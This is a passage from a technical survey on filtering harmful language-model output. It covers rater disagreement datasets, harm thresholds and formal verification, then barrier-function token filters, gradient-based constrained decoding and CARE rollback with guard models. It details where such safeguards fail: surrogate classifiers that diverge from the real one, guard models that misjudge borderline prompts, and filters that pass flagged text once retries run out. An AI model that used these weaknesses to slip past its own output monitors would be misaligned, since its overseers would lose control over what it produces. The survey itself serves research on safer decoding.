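*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to record these differences instead of averaging them away. In one part of the dataset, 104 raters in the United States, chosen for diversity in age, gender and ethnicity, all judged the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a panel of five experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the majority of raters on 34% of conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". A classifier trained on the majority labels would therefore have a much larger safe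 set than one trained on the expert labels.

Some disagreement among raters may come from carelessness or unclear questions, so disagreement alone does not show that they have different values. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work but acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from noise needs further research.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on this point. In the study, 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts, most of them deliberately borderline, on a scale from 0 to 100. They disagreed most about prompts of medium to high harm. One of the most divisive prompts was a question about which tools the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. As with the table of lethal doses, the person asking could be a researcher or someone in crisis.

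People who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated raters gave lower ones. These effects are systematic but small. Demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with combinations of traits included, compared with 27% for features of the prompts.

Individual raters were still fairly predictable. After seeing 100 of one person's ratings, GPT-5 predicted that person's remaining ratings with an average error of about 20 points, compared with about 26 points using the group's average ratings. Part of this gain may come from learning how someone uses the scale, since a person who rates everything high is easy to predict without knowing their values. Even so, the result suggests that much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between individuals that demographic categories mostly miss.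 If so, balancing a group of raters by age and ethnicity would capture only a little of the disagreement.

Raters may also be answering different questions, and a "harmful" label usually doesn't record whom the rater had in mind. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which used images instead of text, people rated how harmful each image was to them and how harmful it would be to others, on a scale from 0 to 4. Men's ratings averaged 0.85 for harm to themselves and 1.24 for harm to others, while women's averaged 1.08 and 1.33. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that the gap between the two ratings was nearly a third as large among Black annotators as among White ones, but could not determine whether the groups had different "others" in mind.

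*Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) calls the DICES dataset demographically imbalanced, expands its prompts across 14 safety domains and uses language models as the raters. This makes it possible to compare many more prompts, but the models' ratings can't show how people would have judged them.

### Choices inside a single number

Combining many judgements into one score requires decisions that are not visible in the score. In DICES, a rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any of 16 questions, so taking a political side counted as much as facilitating violence. The comparison with the experts then used a majority vote across raters, so most raters could overrule the few who objected. If one rater's "unsafe" verdict had been enough, almost every conversation would probably have been labelled unsafe, because a third of all individual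 verdicts were "unsafe".

The same decision arises for a classifier with several categories. Suppose a text scores 0.9 for self-harm and 0.05 for each of four other categories. The average is 0.22 and the maximum is 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.5, the average lets the text through and the maximum blocks it. Keeping one score per category avoids this choice, but each category then needs its own threshold, and a filter must satisfy them all at once. The section "Correcting hidden states with learned constraints" discusses this problem.

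A yes-or-no verdict discards even more information. Li, Mire and colleagues compared the guard model WildGuard with the human ratings. Its verdicts were off by an average of 40 points, slightly worse than random numbers, which were off by 39. Its underlying probabilities were off by 36. A verdict that must be 0 or 100 will be far from the human rating on borderline prompts, so this doesn't show that WildGuard is useless on clear cases.

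The threshold is where values enter most directly. Suppose, generously, that r(x) is the true probability that a reader will come to harm from the text. Let C be the cost of that harm and B the benefit to a reader who uses the text well. Showing the text is worthwhile on balance if (1 − r)·B is at least r·C, which gives the threshold:

τ = B / (B + C)

For the table of doses, r was 0.01. If one harmed reader weighs as much as 50 nurses helped, τ is about 0.02 and the chatbot should show the table. At 1,000 nurses, τ is about 0.001 and it should not. No dataset contains the ratio of C to B, so someone has to decide how much inconvenience to nurses is worth one life, and some people would reject the comparison.

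In practice the developer decides, often indirectly. A company that sets its threshold by the share of harmless requests it is willing to refuse, as Anthropic does, has implicitly chosen a ratio. Letting users set their own thresholds would respect their different views, and *PluriHarms* gives some support for personalised scores. But it would also let a person in crisis switch off the protection. User-set thresholds make even less sense for harms to third parties, such as those from weapons or fraud, because the user isn't the one at risk.

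### Narrow proxies and formal specifications

For some harms, none of this may matter much. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, and the possible damage is enormous. Any sensible ratio of C to B gives a threshold near zero, so people with different values can agree to block the text. The ratings in *PluriHarms* are consistent with this, since disagreement was concentrated below the top of the harm scale, although only about 1% of the prompts were at the top level. Anthropic's experience with chemical weapons suggests that a filter for such text can work with few extra refusals.

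This argument supports using narrow filters, but it gives little reason to call their score a measure of human safety. A list of forbidden content covers only the harms its writers foresaw, and it misses harms that build up gradually. For example, a chatbot could make a lonely user dependent on it over several months without writing any sentence that a classifier should flag.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for specifying acceptable effects formally. In its approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. People can dispute the assumptions in this approach because they are written down, whereas a trained classifier's assumptions are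 hidden in its parameters. Beckers and colleagues also argue for formal definitions of harm, because autonomous systems lack the informal understanding of harm that guides people.

Critics doubt that the first two parts can be built for the harms that matter. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof applies only to a model of the world, and that nobody can model people and physical surroundings precisely enough for strong guarantees. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" that better-behaved concepts should replace. Defenders can reasonably answer that a specification only needs to cover a few outcomes that almost everyone wants to rule out, but this brings them close to the people who favour narrow proxies. The world model would also still be hard to build, because even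 a precisely defined outcome such as an overdose depends on a reader's decisions.

In simple enough settings, developers can limit harm itself. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies software that helps an expert classify something by offering a shortlist of answers. The software does harm when the expert would have been right alone but gets it wrong with the shortlist. Under certain assumptions, the method keeps the average harm below a limit that the user chooses. This works because each case has a correct answer and experts can be tested without the software. When a chatbot writes a table of lethal doses, its developers usually never learn who read it or what the reader did next.

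## Why a safety constraint on text is hard to differentiate

Even if a developer accepts the harmfulness score as an imperfect stand-in for harm, they still have to keep it under the threshold. Control engineers usually enforce such limits with derivatives. For a car, a filter can calculate how the barrier value b changes when the car brakes slightly harder, but text can't be adjusted by arbitrarily small amounts.

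### What a gradient provides

A gradient is a list of slopes. If a state consists of many numbers, the gradient of b, written ∇b, has one slope for each of them: the rate at which b rises when that number increases and the others stay fixed. For a small step s, multiplying each slope by the matching part of the step and adding up the results gives the approximate change in b:

change in b ≈ ∇b · s

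Suppose the state has two numbers, the gradient is (0.3, −0.4), and b is −0.05, just outside the safe set. The smallest step that raises b to zero points along the gradient. Its length is the required increase divided by the gradient's length, or 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, so the step is (0.06, −0.08). In general:

s = (required increase / |∇b|²) · ∇b

With a single constraint, the quadratic program in a safety filter reduces to a formula that uses the gradient of the harmfulness score. Hidden states can contain thousands of numbers, and without a gradient the filter would have to vary them one at a time to find out how each affects the score. Backpropagation, the standard method for differentiating neural networks, computes the whole gradient with only a few times the computation needed for the score itself.

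### Text has no small changes

Deleting "not" from "Do not swallow more than eight tablets a day" turns a warning into an instruction to overdose. A good classifier should score the two versions very differently, although they differ by one token and no sentence lies halfway between them. This is why Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022) call the gradient on discrete text "not well-defined" in *COLD Decoding*.

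A language model computes a continuous number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary just before it picks one, but differentiating through that choice gives no useful slope. Suppose the model uses greedy selection and the two leading candidates have logits of 2.0 and 1.9. Raising the lower logit by 0.05 leaves the token and the text's score unchanged, while raising it by 0.15 switches the token and makes the score jump. The slope of the score with respect to the logit is therefore zero everywhere except at a tie, where it does not exist. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes the same obstacle in training text generators.

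Nor can a filter search through all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens.

### Trying candidate tokens

A filter can avoid using gradients by scoring every candidate token, as Miyaoka and Inoue's filter does. This works with any classifier, even one that a company offers only as an online service, and the classifier scores only real text.

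The drawback is the computation required. At 0.1 seconds per check, the speed of Abdulkadir's classifier, scoring 50,000 candidates one at a time would take about 83 minutes for each token of the answer. Scoring in batches and shortlisting probable candidates greatly reduce this time. The filter also checks only one token ahead. If every candidate scores badly, the scores don't show which earlier word to change.

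### Relaxing tokens and rounding back

COLD, a method by Qin and colleagues, temporarily makes the text continuous. Each position in the answer holds a weight for every token in the vocabulary, such as 70% "cat" and 30% "dog", and the language model receives the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them. An energy function adds up penalties for improbable text and for broken constraints. COLD moves all positions a small step down the energy's gradient, adds random noise and repeats, which is called Langevin dynamics. Because it adjusts the whole answer at once, it can change an early word to suit a later one.

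Each position must end up with a single token, but taking the one with the largest weight could make the text less fluent. Qin and colleagues therefore chose the token with the largest weight from the language model's most probable tokens at that position. For some tasks, they also had to add the required words to this list. Rounding to single tokens can thus undo what the gradient steps achieved, because those steps improved a blend of words rather than the final text. The constraints in these experiments concerned keywords and story coherence, not harm.

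Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, applied a related method, MuCoLa, to toxic language. MuCoLa shifts the embeddings directly and, after every step, replaces each one with the nearest embedding of a real token. In simplified form, its energy is:

energy = −log P(text) + λ · (toxicity − threshold)

The weight λ grows while the toxicity is above the threshold and shrinks towards zero once it is below, so a text that satisfies the constraint is judged only by its probability.

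The test used GPT-2 Large and 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each. Perspective API, a separate toxicity scorer, rated the results. Without a constraint, 52% of prompts had at least one continuation that scored above 0.5. MuCoLa reduced this to 8.8%, compared with 11.8% for DExperts, the strongest competing method. MuCoLa's constraint required a toxicity score below 0.01 from its own classifier, so the remaining failures must come from texts that never met the constraint or from disagreement between that classifier and Perspective. Generation took 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary decoding, and the length of the text had to be set in advance.

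COLD and MuCoLa also fail to sample from the distributions that their energy functions define, as Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*. COLD feeds the language model vectors that don't match any word. MuCoLa returns to real tokens but uses only the energy function's gradients there, and gradients at isolated points don't determine the differences in energy between those points.

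Du and colleagues proposed samplers that use the gradient only to suggest new tokens, then accept or reject each suggestion by comparing the actual energies. These generally produced more fluent text that followed the constraints better. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) also uses gradients to help sample among real tokens. Slow speed has been a persistent problem. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) reported that all the gradient-based samplers it tested were considerably slower than ordinary sampling.

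More recent work applies relaxation to diffusion language models, which refine all positions of an answer together over many rounds. *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025) corrects the draft during generation to keep a surrogate model's toxicity score under a threshold. It reports that every output met the constraint at each threshold tested. This is a better result than MuCoLa's, but the same surrogate was used for both the constraint and the evaluation, whereas MuCoLa was evaluated with a separate scorer. *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports an overhead of 5 to 20 times for this correction and replaces it with a formula that adjusts the logits directly.

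### Taking gradients in hidden states

Hidden states are continuous, so a classifier that reads them has a usable gradient without any relaxation of the text. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces BarrierSteer, a method that uses such classifiers to shift the hidden state. The classifiers are small compared with the language model, so computing the gradient takes little compute, and the shifted state needs no rounding.

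The discreteness returns when the model picks a token from the shifted state. A shift can raise b(z) without changing which token is chosen. A guarantee about b(z) also applies to hidden states, not directly to the words. Each new token makes the hidden state jump, while the control theory assumes smooth motion. Tran and colleagues treat the difference between two successive states as a velocity and assume that this describes the motion well enough over one step.

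### Replacing the classifier with a smooth surrogate

Some classifiers have no usable gradient even on continuous inputs. An online service, for example, may return only a score. Many networks also contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Singh and colleagues need first and second derivatives, which don't exist at such a jump. Their remedy is to run the filter on a smooth surrogate, such as a second network with smooth units trained to imitate the classifier.

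Write r̃ for the surrogate's score and b̃ = τ − r̃ for its barrier value. Suppose the two scores never differ by more than η, and the filter keeps b̃ at or above a safety margin ε. The classifier's own barrier value then has a lower limit:

1. Since the scores differ by at most η, r ≤ r̃ + η.
2. Therefore b = τ − r ≥ τ − r̃ − η = b̃ − η.
3. The filter ensures b̃ ≥ ε, so b ≥ ε − η.

If the threshold is 0.5, a margin of 0.10 keeps the surrogate's score at or below 0.40. If the classifier's score differs from the surrogate's by at most 0.05, it stays at or below 0.45, which leaves a margin of 0.05. If the difference could be as large as 0.15, the classifier's score could reach 0.55, and the bound would no longer guarantee safety.

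For some functions, η follows from a formula. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, required part of a generated image to match one of two pictures of a window, A or B. The barrier value is the larger of b_A and b_B, which has a kink where the two are equal. They smoothed it with:

b̃ = (1/k) · log(e^(k·b_A) + e^(k·b_B))

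This approximation exceeds the true maximum by at most η = (log 2)/k. With k = 10, η is about 0.07, so subtracting it from a margin of 0.10 leaves about 0.03.

No such formula connects a harmfulness classifier to a surrogate network trained to imitate it. The bound depends on the largest difference between their scores over every state that the filtered model can reach, which an average over test data can hide. Suppose the two scores agree to within 0.05 on 9,999 texts, but on one text the surrogate gives 0.3 and the classifier 0.9. Then η is at least 0.6, and the bound is too loose to be useful. Such cases may come up more often in use than in testing, because the filter steers the model towards states that the surrogate scores as safe, including those it scores wrongly. Nobody has measured η for a large model. Singh and colleagues tested their filter on a two-token transformer with a score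 that was already smooth, so they did not need a surrogate.

Even a tiny η would only show that the surrogate agrees with the classifier. If the classifier underestimates the harmfulness of a poison recipe written as a poem, a surrogate that closely matches it will too.

### When the gradient vanishes or misleads

A score can be perfectly smooth and still give a filter nothing to work with. Squeezing a logit into the range from 0 to 1, as most classifiers do, flattens the score near both ends. The slope of r with respect to the logit is r·(1 − r). A text that the classifier confidently rates as harmful therefore has almost no slope, just when the filter needs one. Kumar and colleagues used the logarithm of the classifier's probability to improve its gradients. For the probability that a text is harmless, 1 − r, the effect is large:

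| Harmfulness score r | Slope of r | Slope of log(1 − r), without its sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.999 |

A barrier on log(1 − r) can have exactly the same safe set as a barrier on the score r. But the logarithm makes the slope about 1,000 times as steep at r = 0.999. It also changes distances inside the set, so the same retention factor γ would block different tokens.

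The logarithm doesn't help where the logit itself is flat. In the model of Singh and colleagues, states lie on a closed surface, so a smooth score must have a highest and a lowest point, where the slope is zero. The safe set may also contain saddle points, which are flat but neither peaks nor troughs. The correction grows without limit as the state approaches any of these points. In the earlier example, a gradient of length 0.5 required a step of 0.1. With a gradient of length 0.005, the same increase in b requires a step of 10. The slope describes b only near the current state, so its prediction over that distance may be badly wrong. Singh and colleagues exclude the areas around flat points from their guarantee, so it no longer holds if the state enters one.

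A strong gradient can also point in a useless direction. A classifier learns from states that real text produces, and its training places few limits on its scores for other states. Following the gradient can lead to a state that the language model would never reach by itself, where a very low harmfulness score is unreliable and the model may write nonsense. When Kumar and colleagues let the embeddings move freely in preliminary experiments, without returning them to real tokens, most of the low-energy solutions were garbled text. Hidden-state steering has no list of valid states to return to, so its main protection is keeping the correction small.

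### Image generators have an easier task

A diffusion model for images starts from random noise and refines it over many steps. In the experiments of Gadginmath and colleagues, each picture had 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 196,608 numbers. Making one pixel slightly darker gives another valid picture that looks almost the same, so the gradient of a barrier value with respect to the pixels describes how the value responds to small changes that can actually be made to the picture.

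The initial noise nearly always violates the constraint, so the method first relaxes it by adding a slack to the barrier value b. The slack is at least as large as the initial violation and shrinks to zero by the last step. If the noise has a barrier value of −0.8, the slack might be 0.8 at the start, 0.4 halfway and 0 at the end. The relaxed barrier value must meet the usual discrete condition at every step, and a gradient formula gives the smallest correction that achieves this. Most corrections happen early, before the details of the output are fixed. A model that writes from left to right has no such period, because each token is final once chosen.

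One experiment fixed a 50 × 70 pixel window in pictures of bedrooms, and another set the colours of the lowest third. Every picture satisfied its constraint. With the window fixed, the rest of the picture kept about 90% of its usual diversity, and generation took roughly 13% longer. The proof covers the exact barrier condition, but the program enforces an approximation based on slopes. Gadginmath and colleagues do not prove a limit on the accumulated error.

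Constraints on pixel colour suit the method unusually well. The barrier value is a tolerance minus the squared distance between a pixel's colour and its target. Wherever the constraint applies, the barrier's slope is zero only when the colour already matches the target, so the filter never gets stuck at a flat point.

Results were worse when the constraint and the correction applied to different things. Stable Diffusion refines a compressed representation, which a decoder then turns into a picture. Correcting the representation moved the pictures towards the constraint, but they did not satisfy it exactly because the decoder distorts the result. Steering a language model's hidden states to constrain its text has a similar problem, and choosing a discrete token adds further error.

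Gadginmath and colleagues also tried barriers against inappropriate content, using neural classifiers and confidence scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a description. These preliminary attempts failed several times. The classifiers sometimes rated unsafe pictures as safe with high confidence, so the barrier condition already held and the filter did nothing.

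## Blocking next tokens that lower the safety score too fast

Miyaoka and Inoue's token filter, which needs no gradients, sits between the language model and the selection rule. They call the combined system CBF-LLM.

### One step of the filter

To add one token to a text x, the system goes through five steps:

1. The language model computes a probability P(t) for every token t in its vocabulary, and the filter ranks the tokens from most to least probable.
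2. Starting at the top, the filter adds a token to the text and computes the new barrier value, b(x + t).
3. It permits the token if b(x + t) ≥ γ · b(x). Otherwise it sets the token's probability to zero.
4. It stops once it has found K permitted tokens.
5. It divides the probabilities of the permitted tokens by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and the selection rule draws the next token from them.

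Step 4 avoids most of the computation, because the classifier usually scores a few dozen candidates instead of the whole vocabulary. But only permitted tokens count toward K, so if the filter blocks many candidates, it has to go far down the ranking, to tokens to which the language model assigns a very low probability.

Suppose the goal is to keep feedback on an essay positive. The text so far is "Thanks for your essay. It is", its barrier value is 0.4, and there are only four candidates. The last three columns give each token's probability after filtering, with a dash for a blocked token:

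| Next token | Probability | New b | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak | 0.50 | −0.1 | – | – | – |
| long | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.60 | – | – |
| decent | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.75 | – |
| superb | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

With γ at 0, the lowest permitted value of b is 0, and the filter blocks only "weak", which would take the text out of the safe set. With γ at 0.5, the minimum is 0.2, and the filter also blocks "long", although the text would still be safe with that word. With γ at 1, the minimum is 0.4, and the model has to write "superb", which it would otherwise choose one time in twenty.

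### Why rescaling is the smallest change

A safety filter for a car picks the permitted acceleration closest to the driver's request. Miyaoka and Inoue prove a similar result for text. Among all probability distributions that give the blocked tokens zero probability, the rescaled one is closest to the original. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(t) · ln(Q(t) / P(t))

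P is the original distribution, Q is the new one, and the sum runs over all tokens with positive probability under Q. The divergence is zero if the two are identical, and it grows as Q puts more probability on tokens that are unlikely under P.

Their proof uses Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter one. Let m be the total original probability of the permitted tokens, and let R(t) = P(t)/m be the rescaled distribution. Since Q puts all its probability on permitted tokens, P(t) can be replaced by m · R(t):

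D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(t) · ln(Q(t) / R(t)) − ln m = D(Q‖R) − ln m

The term −ln m, where m is the total probability of the tokens the filter keeps, is the same for every Q. The term D(Q‖R) is never negative and is zero only if Q equals R. So R is the best choice, and the smallest possible sum of the two terms is −ln m.

In the essay example, the filter keeps 0.5, 0.2 or 0.05 of the probability, with divergences of 0.69, 1.61 and 3.00 respectively. The permitted tokens also keep their relative probabilities, so "long", which was twice as probable as "decent" before the filter, remains so when γ is 0.

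The direction of the divergence matters because D(P‖Q) divides by Q(t), which is zero for any blocked token. Blocking even one token would make it infinite, so it would be the same for a light intervention as for a heavy one. The proof applies to the full set of permitted tokens. The practical version stops at K of them and discards the rest, so its divergence is slightly larger than the minimum.

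A more serious limitation is that the filter minimizes the change at each token rather than over the whole text, so a small change now can require a much larger one later. Suppose the model gives each of two permitted next tokens a probability of 0.5. After the first token, only 1% of the model's probability goes to permitted continuations, while after the second, all of it does. Because both tokens are permitted, the filter leaves their probabilities unchanged. It therefore picks the first token half the time and then has to force a very unlikely continuation. Its expected divergence from the model over the two steps is 0.5 × −ln 0.01, or 2.30. A filter that minimized divergence over both steps would choose the first token only about 1% of the time, with a total divergence of 0.68.

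### Keeping Llama 3 positive

Miyaoka and Inoue tested the filter on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The goal was positive sentiment, not safety. A RoBERTa classifier, trained on posts from Twitter, gives each text a probability of being positive, neutral or negative, and the barrier value is:

b(x) = P(positive) − the larger of P(neutral) and P(negative)

A text with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has a barrier value of 0.5. Neutral text has a negative barrier value, so "The shop opens at nine" would probably count as unsafe. A harm filter would allow nearly all such sentences, so the number of blocked tokens in this experiment is weak evidence of how often one would intervene.

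The experiment used 50 five-token openings from Reddit posts. Each opening had a positive barrier value, but unfiltered Llama 3 had continued it into text with a negative one. The model then continued each opening with up to 30 new tokens at each setting of γ, with K set to 30. GPT-5-mini rated the results for naturalness and positiveness, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Blocked tokens per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
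|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| γ = 0 | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| γ = 0.2 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.6 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| γ = 1 | about 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

With γ from 0 to 0.8, the filter made the text more positive but slightly less natural, and generation took roughly a fifth longer per token. At γ = 1, the filter blocked about 350 candidates for every token written, and generation took almost five times as long as without a filter. The text became much more positive but also stranger. One opening, "I agree with you on", continued normally for a few words and then turned into hashtags such as "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa". The classifier was trained on tweets, so the filter probably selected a kind of text that the classifier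 scores highly rather than better positive writing.

Miyaoka and Inoue conclude that γ should lie strictly between 0 and 1, and they describe γ = 1 as equivalent to a plain blocklist. That description looks like a slip, because their own formula gives the blocklist at γ = 0. In the first version of their work, they used the parameter 1 − γ and set it to 1 for the blocklist, which also makes γ = 0.

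The blocklist is the row for γ = 0, and its results are about as good as those for 0.2 to 0.8. Mistaking γ = 1 for the blocklist would make the barrier condition look clearly better on speed and naturalness. The small differences between the rows from 0 to 0.8 follow no clear pattern, which suggests noise, as is likely with 50 openings and ratings by a language model. In the first version, Miyaoka and Inoue reported that the barrier condition achieved the goal with fewer interventions than the blocklist. The later figures support this at 0.2 and 0.6 but not at 0.4 or 0.8. So there is good evidence that checking candidates in advance works for sentiment, but very little that limiting the rate of decline adds anything.

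The ratings by GPT-5-mini are useful because they don't come from the classifier inside the filter. The filter is built so that this classifier rates its output positive. GPT-5-mini rated filtered text 0.35 to 0.385 at the moderate settings, compared with 0.242 for unfiltered text. That is an improvement, but a much smaller one than the classifier's ratings would suggest. Miyaoka and Inoue call for more objective evaluation in future work.

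### Looking three tokens ahead

A one-token filter can block a sentence that starts badly but ends well. Miyaoka and Inoue's example is "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" The filter may block "clumsy" because it scores the text before the compliment appears.

Their remedy is to check short sequences instead of single tokens. The language model generates candidate sequences of H tokens, and the filter keeps each one if the barrier value at its end is at least γ times the current value. Once the filter has kept K sequences, it picks one at random, weighted by their probabilities under the language model, and adds it to the text.

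The barrier condition now applies only at the end of each sequence, so the text may leave the safe set partway through one. If the system showed each token as it was written and the answer was cut off there, the user could see only "You are clumsy". The method also uses the model's probabilities twice, once to generate the candidates and again to choose among them. If one permitted sequence is twice as probable as another, the filter will choose it about four times as often when K is large. The proof that the filter makes the smallest change therefore doesn't apply to this version.

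Miyaoka and Inoue compared it with blockwise best-of-K, an existing method that generates K sequences and always takes the one with the highest score, however low that score is. Both methods used sequences of three tokens, and the filter had γ at 0.2. In each cell, the filter comes first and best-of-K second:

| K | Non-positive texts | Naturalness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% / 30% | 0.722 / 0.592 | 0.157 / 0.309 |
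| 4 | 0% / 2% | 0.718 / 0.695 | 0.333 / 0.655 |
| 5 | 0% / 0% | 0.727 / 0.701 | 0.419 / 1.05 |

The 30% at K = 2 shows a weakness of best-of-K, which has to use one of its two candidates even if both are bad. The filter keeps generating until it has two good ones. This makes the comparison uneven, because the filter may look at many more than K sequences. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of sequences. Best-of-K already had no failures with five.

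The filter's zeros call for the same caution as before, because the experiment counts a text as positive when the filter's own score is positive. A filter that accepts only positive scores can hardly fail that test.

For the same K, the filter generates at least as many sequences as best-of-K, yet it took about half the time or less, so the timings probably reflect how the two programs were written. Both methods also scored far higher on naturalness than unfiltered Llama 3 did in the first experiment, which suggests that the ratings in the two experiments aren't comparable.

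### When no token qualifies

Miyaoka and Inoue do not prove that their filter will always find a permitted token. Their published algorithm keeps searching until it has K permitted tokens and has no instruction for what to do if the vocabulary contains fewer. If there are none at all, the rescaling step divides by zero. (Dead ends come up again in "Scoring where a text or conversation is heading".)

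The 10,500 blocked tokens at γ = 1 show how scarce permitted tokens can become. The barrier value in this experiment can't exceed 1, so a filter that never lets it fall allows a narrower range of values as the text goes on. Once a text reaches 0.98, every later token must keep it at 0.98 or above, and even a harmless "the" could be blocked for lowering the value slightly.

Using several filters at once makes a dead end more likely. According to Miyaoka and Inoue, one advantage of their design is that a developer can add a second filter, for instance to keep text easy enough for children, without retraining anything. In the essay example with γ at 0.5, the first filter permits "decent" and "superb". If the second filter blocks "superb" as too difficult, only "decent" remains, and the divergence rises from 1.61 to 1.90. If it also blocks "decent", nothing remains, although each filter alone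 would have left the model a choice.

Miyaoka and Inoue mention that the condition could be loosened by requiring the next token to satisfy it with a certain probability instead of always. The guarantee would then weaken quickly as the text gets longer. If each token independently had a 99% chance of satisfying the condition, all 30 tokens of a short text would satisfy it only 74% of the time.

### Deleting text and writing it again

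Because the filter only blocks next tokens, it can't remove text the model has already written. Once a text has reached the line "Here is how to build the device:", every natural continuation may be harmful, so the filter may have to block them all and leave only unnatural ones. Rollback methods instead delete the most recent text and have the model rewrite it.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, describe a method of this kind, which Hu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. CARE doesn't use a barrier value. A guard model reads the user's request and the answer so far and gives a verdict of safe or unsafe. The system works as follows:

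1. It holds back the most recent tokens, 40 in the main experiment, in a buffer that the user can't see.
2. After every 20 new tokens, the guard model checks the whole answer, including the buffer. It therefore checks each token about twice before the user sees it.
3. If the verdict is "unsafe", the system deletes the buffer and resets the language model to the point where the buffer began.
4. The language model fills the buffer again, with some change intended to make the new text safer.
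5. The guard model checks the result. The system repeats steps 3 and 4 until the text passes or it runs out of attempts, of which the main experiment allowed five.

If every attempt fails, the system continues the answer anyway, so the user receives some text that the guard model has flagged. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the system could refuse instead.

For step 4, the paper compares four ways to rewrite the buffer. The simplest is to sample again with the same settings, which may give a better result by chance.

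Contrastive decoding subtracts a multiple of a second language model's logits from the first model's logits. The second model is trained and prompted to comply with anything, so the tokens it favours become less likely. Args decoding instead has the guard model score the ten most probable next tokens and adds a multiple of each token's score to its logit. This resembles Miyaoka and Inoue's filter, except that a bad score makes a token less likely without ruling it out.

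Hu and colleagues devised the fourth way, introspection. The system shows the language model its flagged answer and tells it to criticise itself briefly, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The system inserts the criticism into the answer at the start of the new buffer, and the model continues from there. In one example, a user asks how to make a walkway slippery, and the original answer recommends liquid soap and wax. With introspection, the model breaks off after suggesting water, apologises, and explains how to make a walkway less slippery.

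Introspection isn't quite invisible to the user, although Hu and colleagues describe the whole process that way. The user sees an apology for text that is no longer there. In another example, about finding out where a girl lives, the model apologises three times before it finishes.

### What rollback achieved

Hu and colleagues tested the methods with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on BeaverTails, a collection of prompts for testing safety. GPT-4o judged quality by comparing each answer with one it had written. The quality score is the share of comparisons that the tested system won, with strong preferences counted three times. The average wait is the number of tokens a user has to wait for. Each answer's wait is the buffer length, plus another buffer length for every rewrite, so with a buffer of 40, an answer with no rewrites has a wait of 40 and one with five has a wait of 240.

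| Method | Harmful answers | Quality | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 12.28% | – | – |
| Contrastive decoding on every token | 6.55% | 0.01 | – |
| Args decoding on every token | 11.59% | 53.12 | – |
| Rollback, same settings | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Rollback with contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Rollback with Args decoding | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| Rollback with introspection | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

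The figures for contrastive and Args decoding are for the strongest settings tested. Contrastive decoding on every token made the model useless. On harmless text the two models mostly agree, so subtracting one set of logits from the other probably removes much of what makes ordinary words likely. When the system applied it only after an alarm, quality recovered to nearly 50 and the share of harmful answers fell even further. This is the strongest result in the paper, and it supports intervening only when necessary.

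Sampling again with the same settings helped much less, reducing harmful answers by less than a fifth. The request and the start of the answer stay in the context, so the model tends to write much the same thing again. The apology seems to help because it changes that context. Inserting only the opening phrase lowered the rate of harmful answers to 6.09%, asking only for self-criticism lowered it to 5.79%, and doing both lowered it to 4.53%. Replacing the phrase with "...wait" worked about as well, at 4.44%.

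A simpler version of CARE rolls back only once and then keeps the intervention on for the rest of the answer. Because it makes no further checks, its safety depends on the intervention being strong enough. With contrastive decoding at full strength, it produced fewer harmful answers than the full system, 3.54% against 4.57%, and cut the average wait to about 40 tokens, but quality fell from 49.63 to 45.41. At three-quarters strength, it was less safe than the full system, with 9.57% harmful answers against 7.32%.

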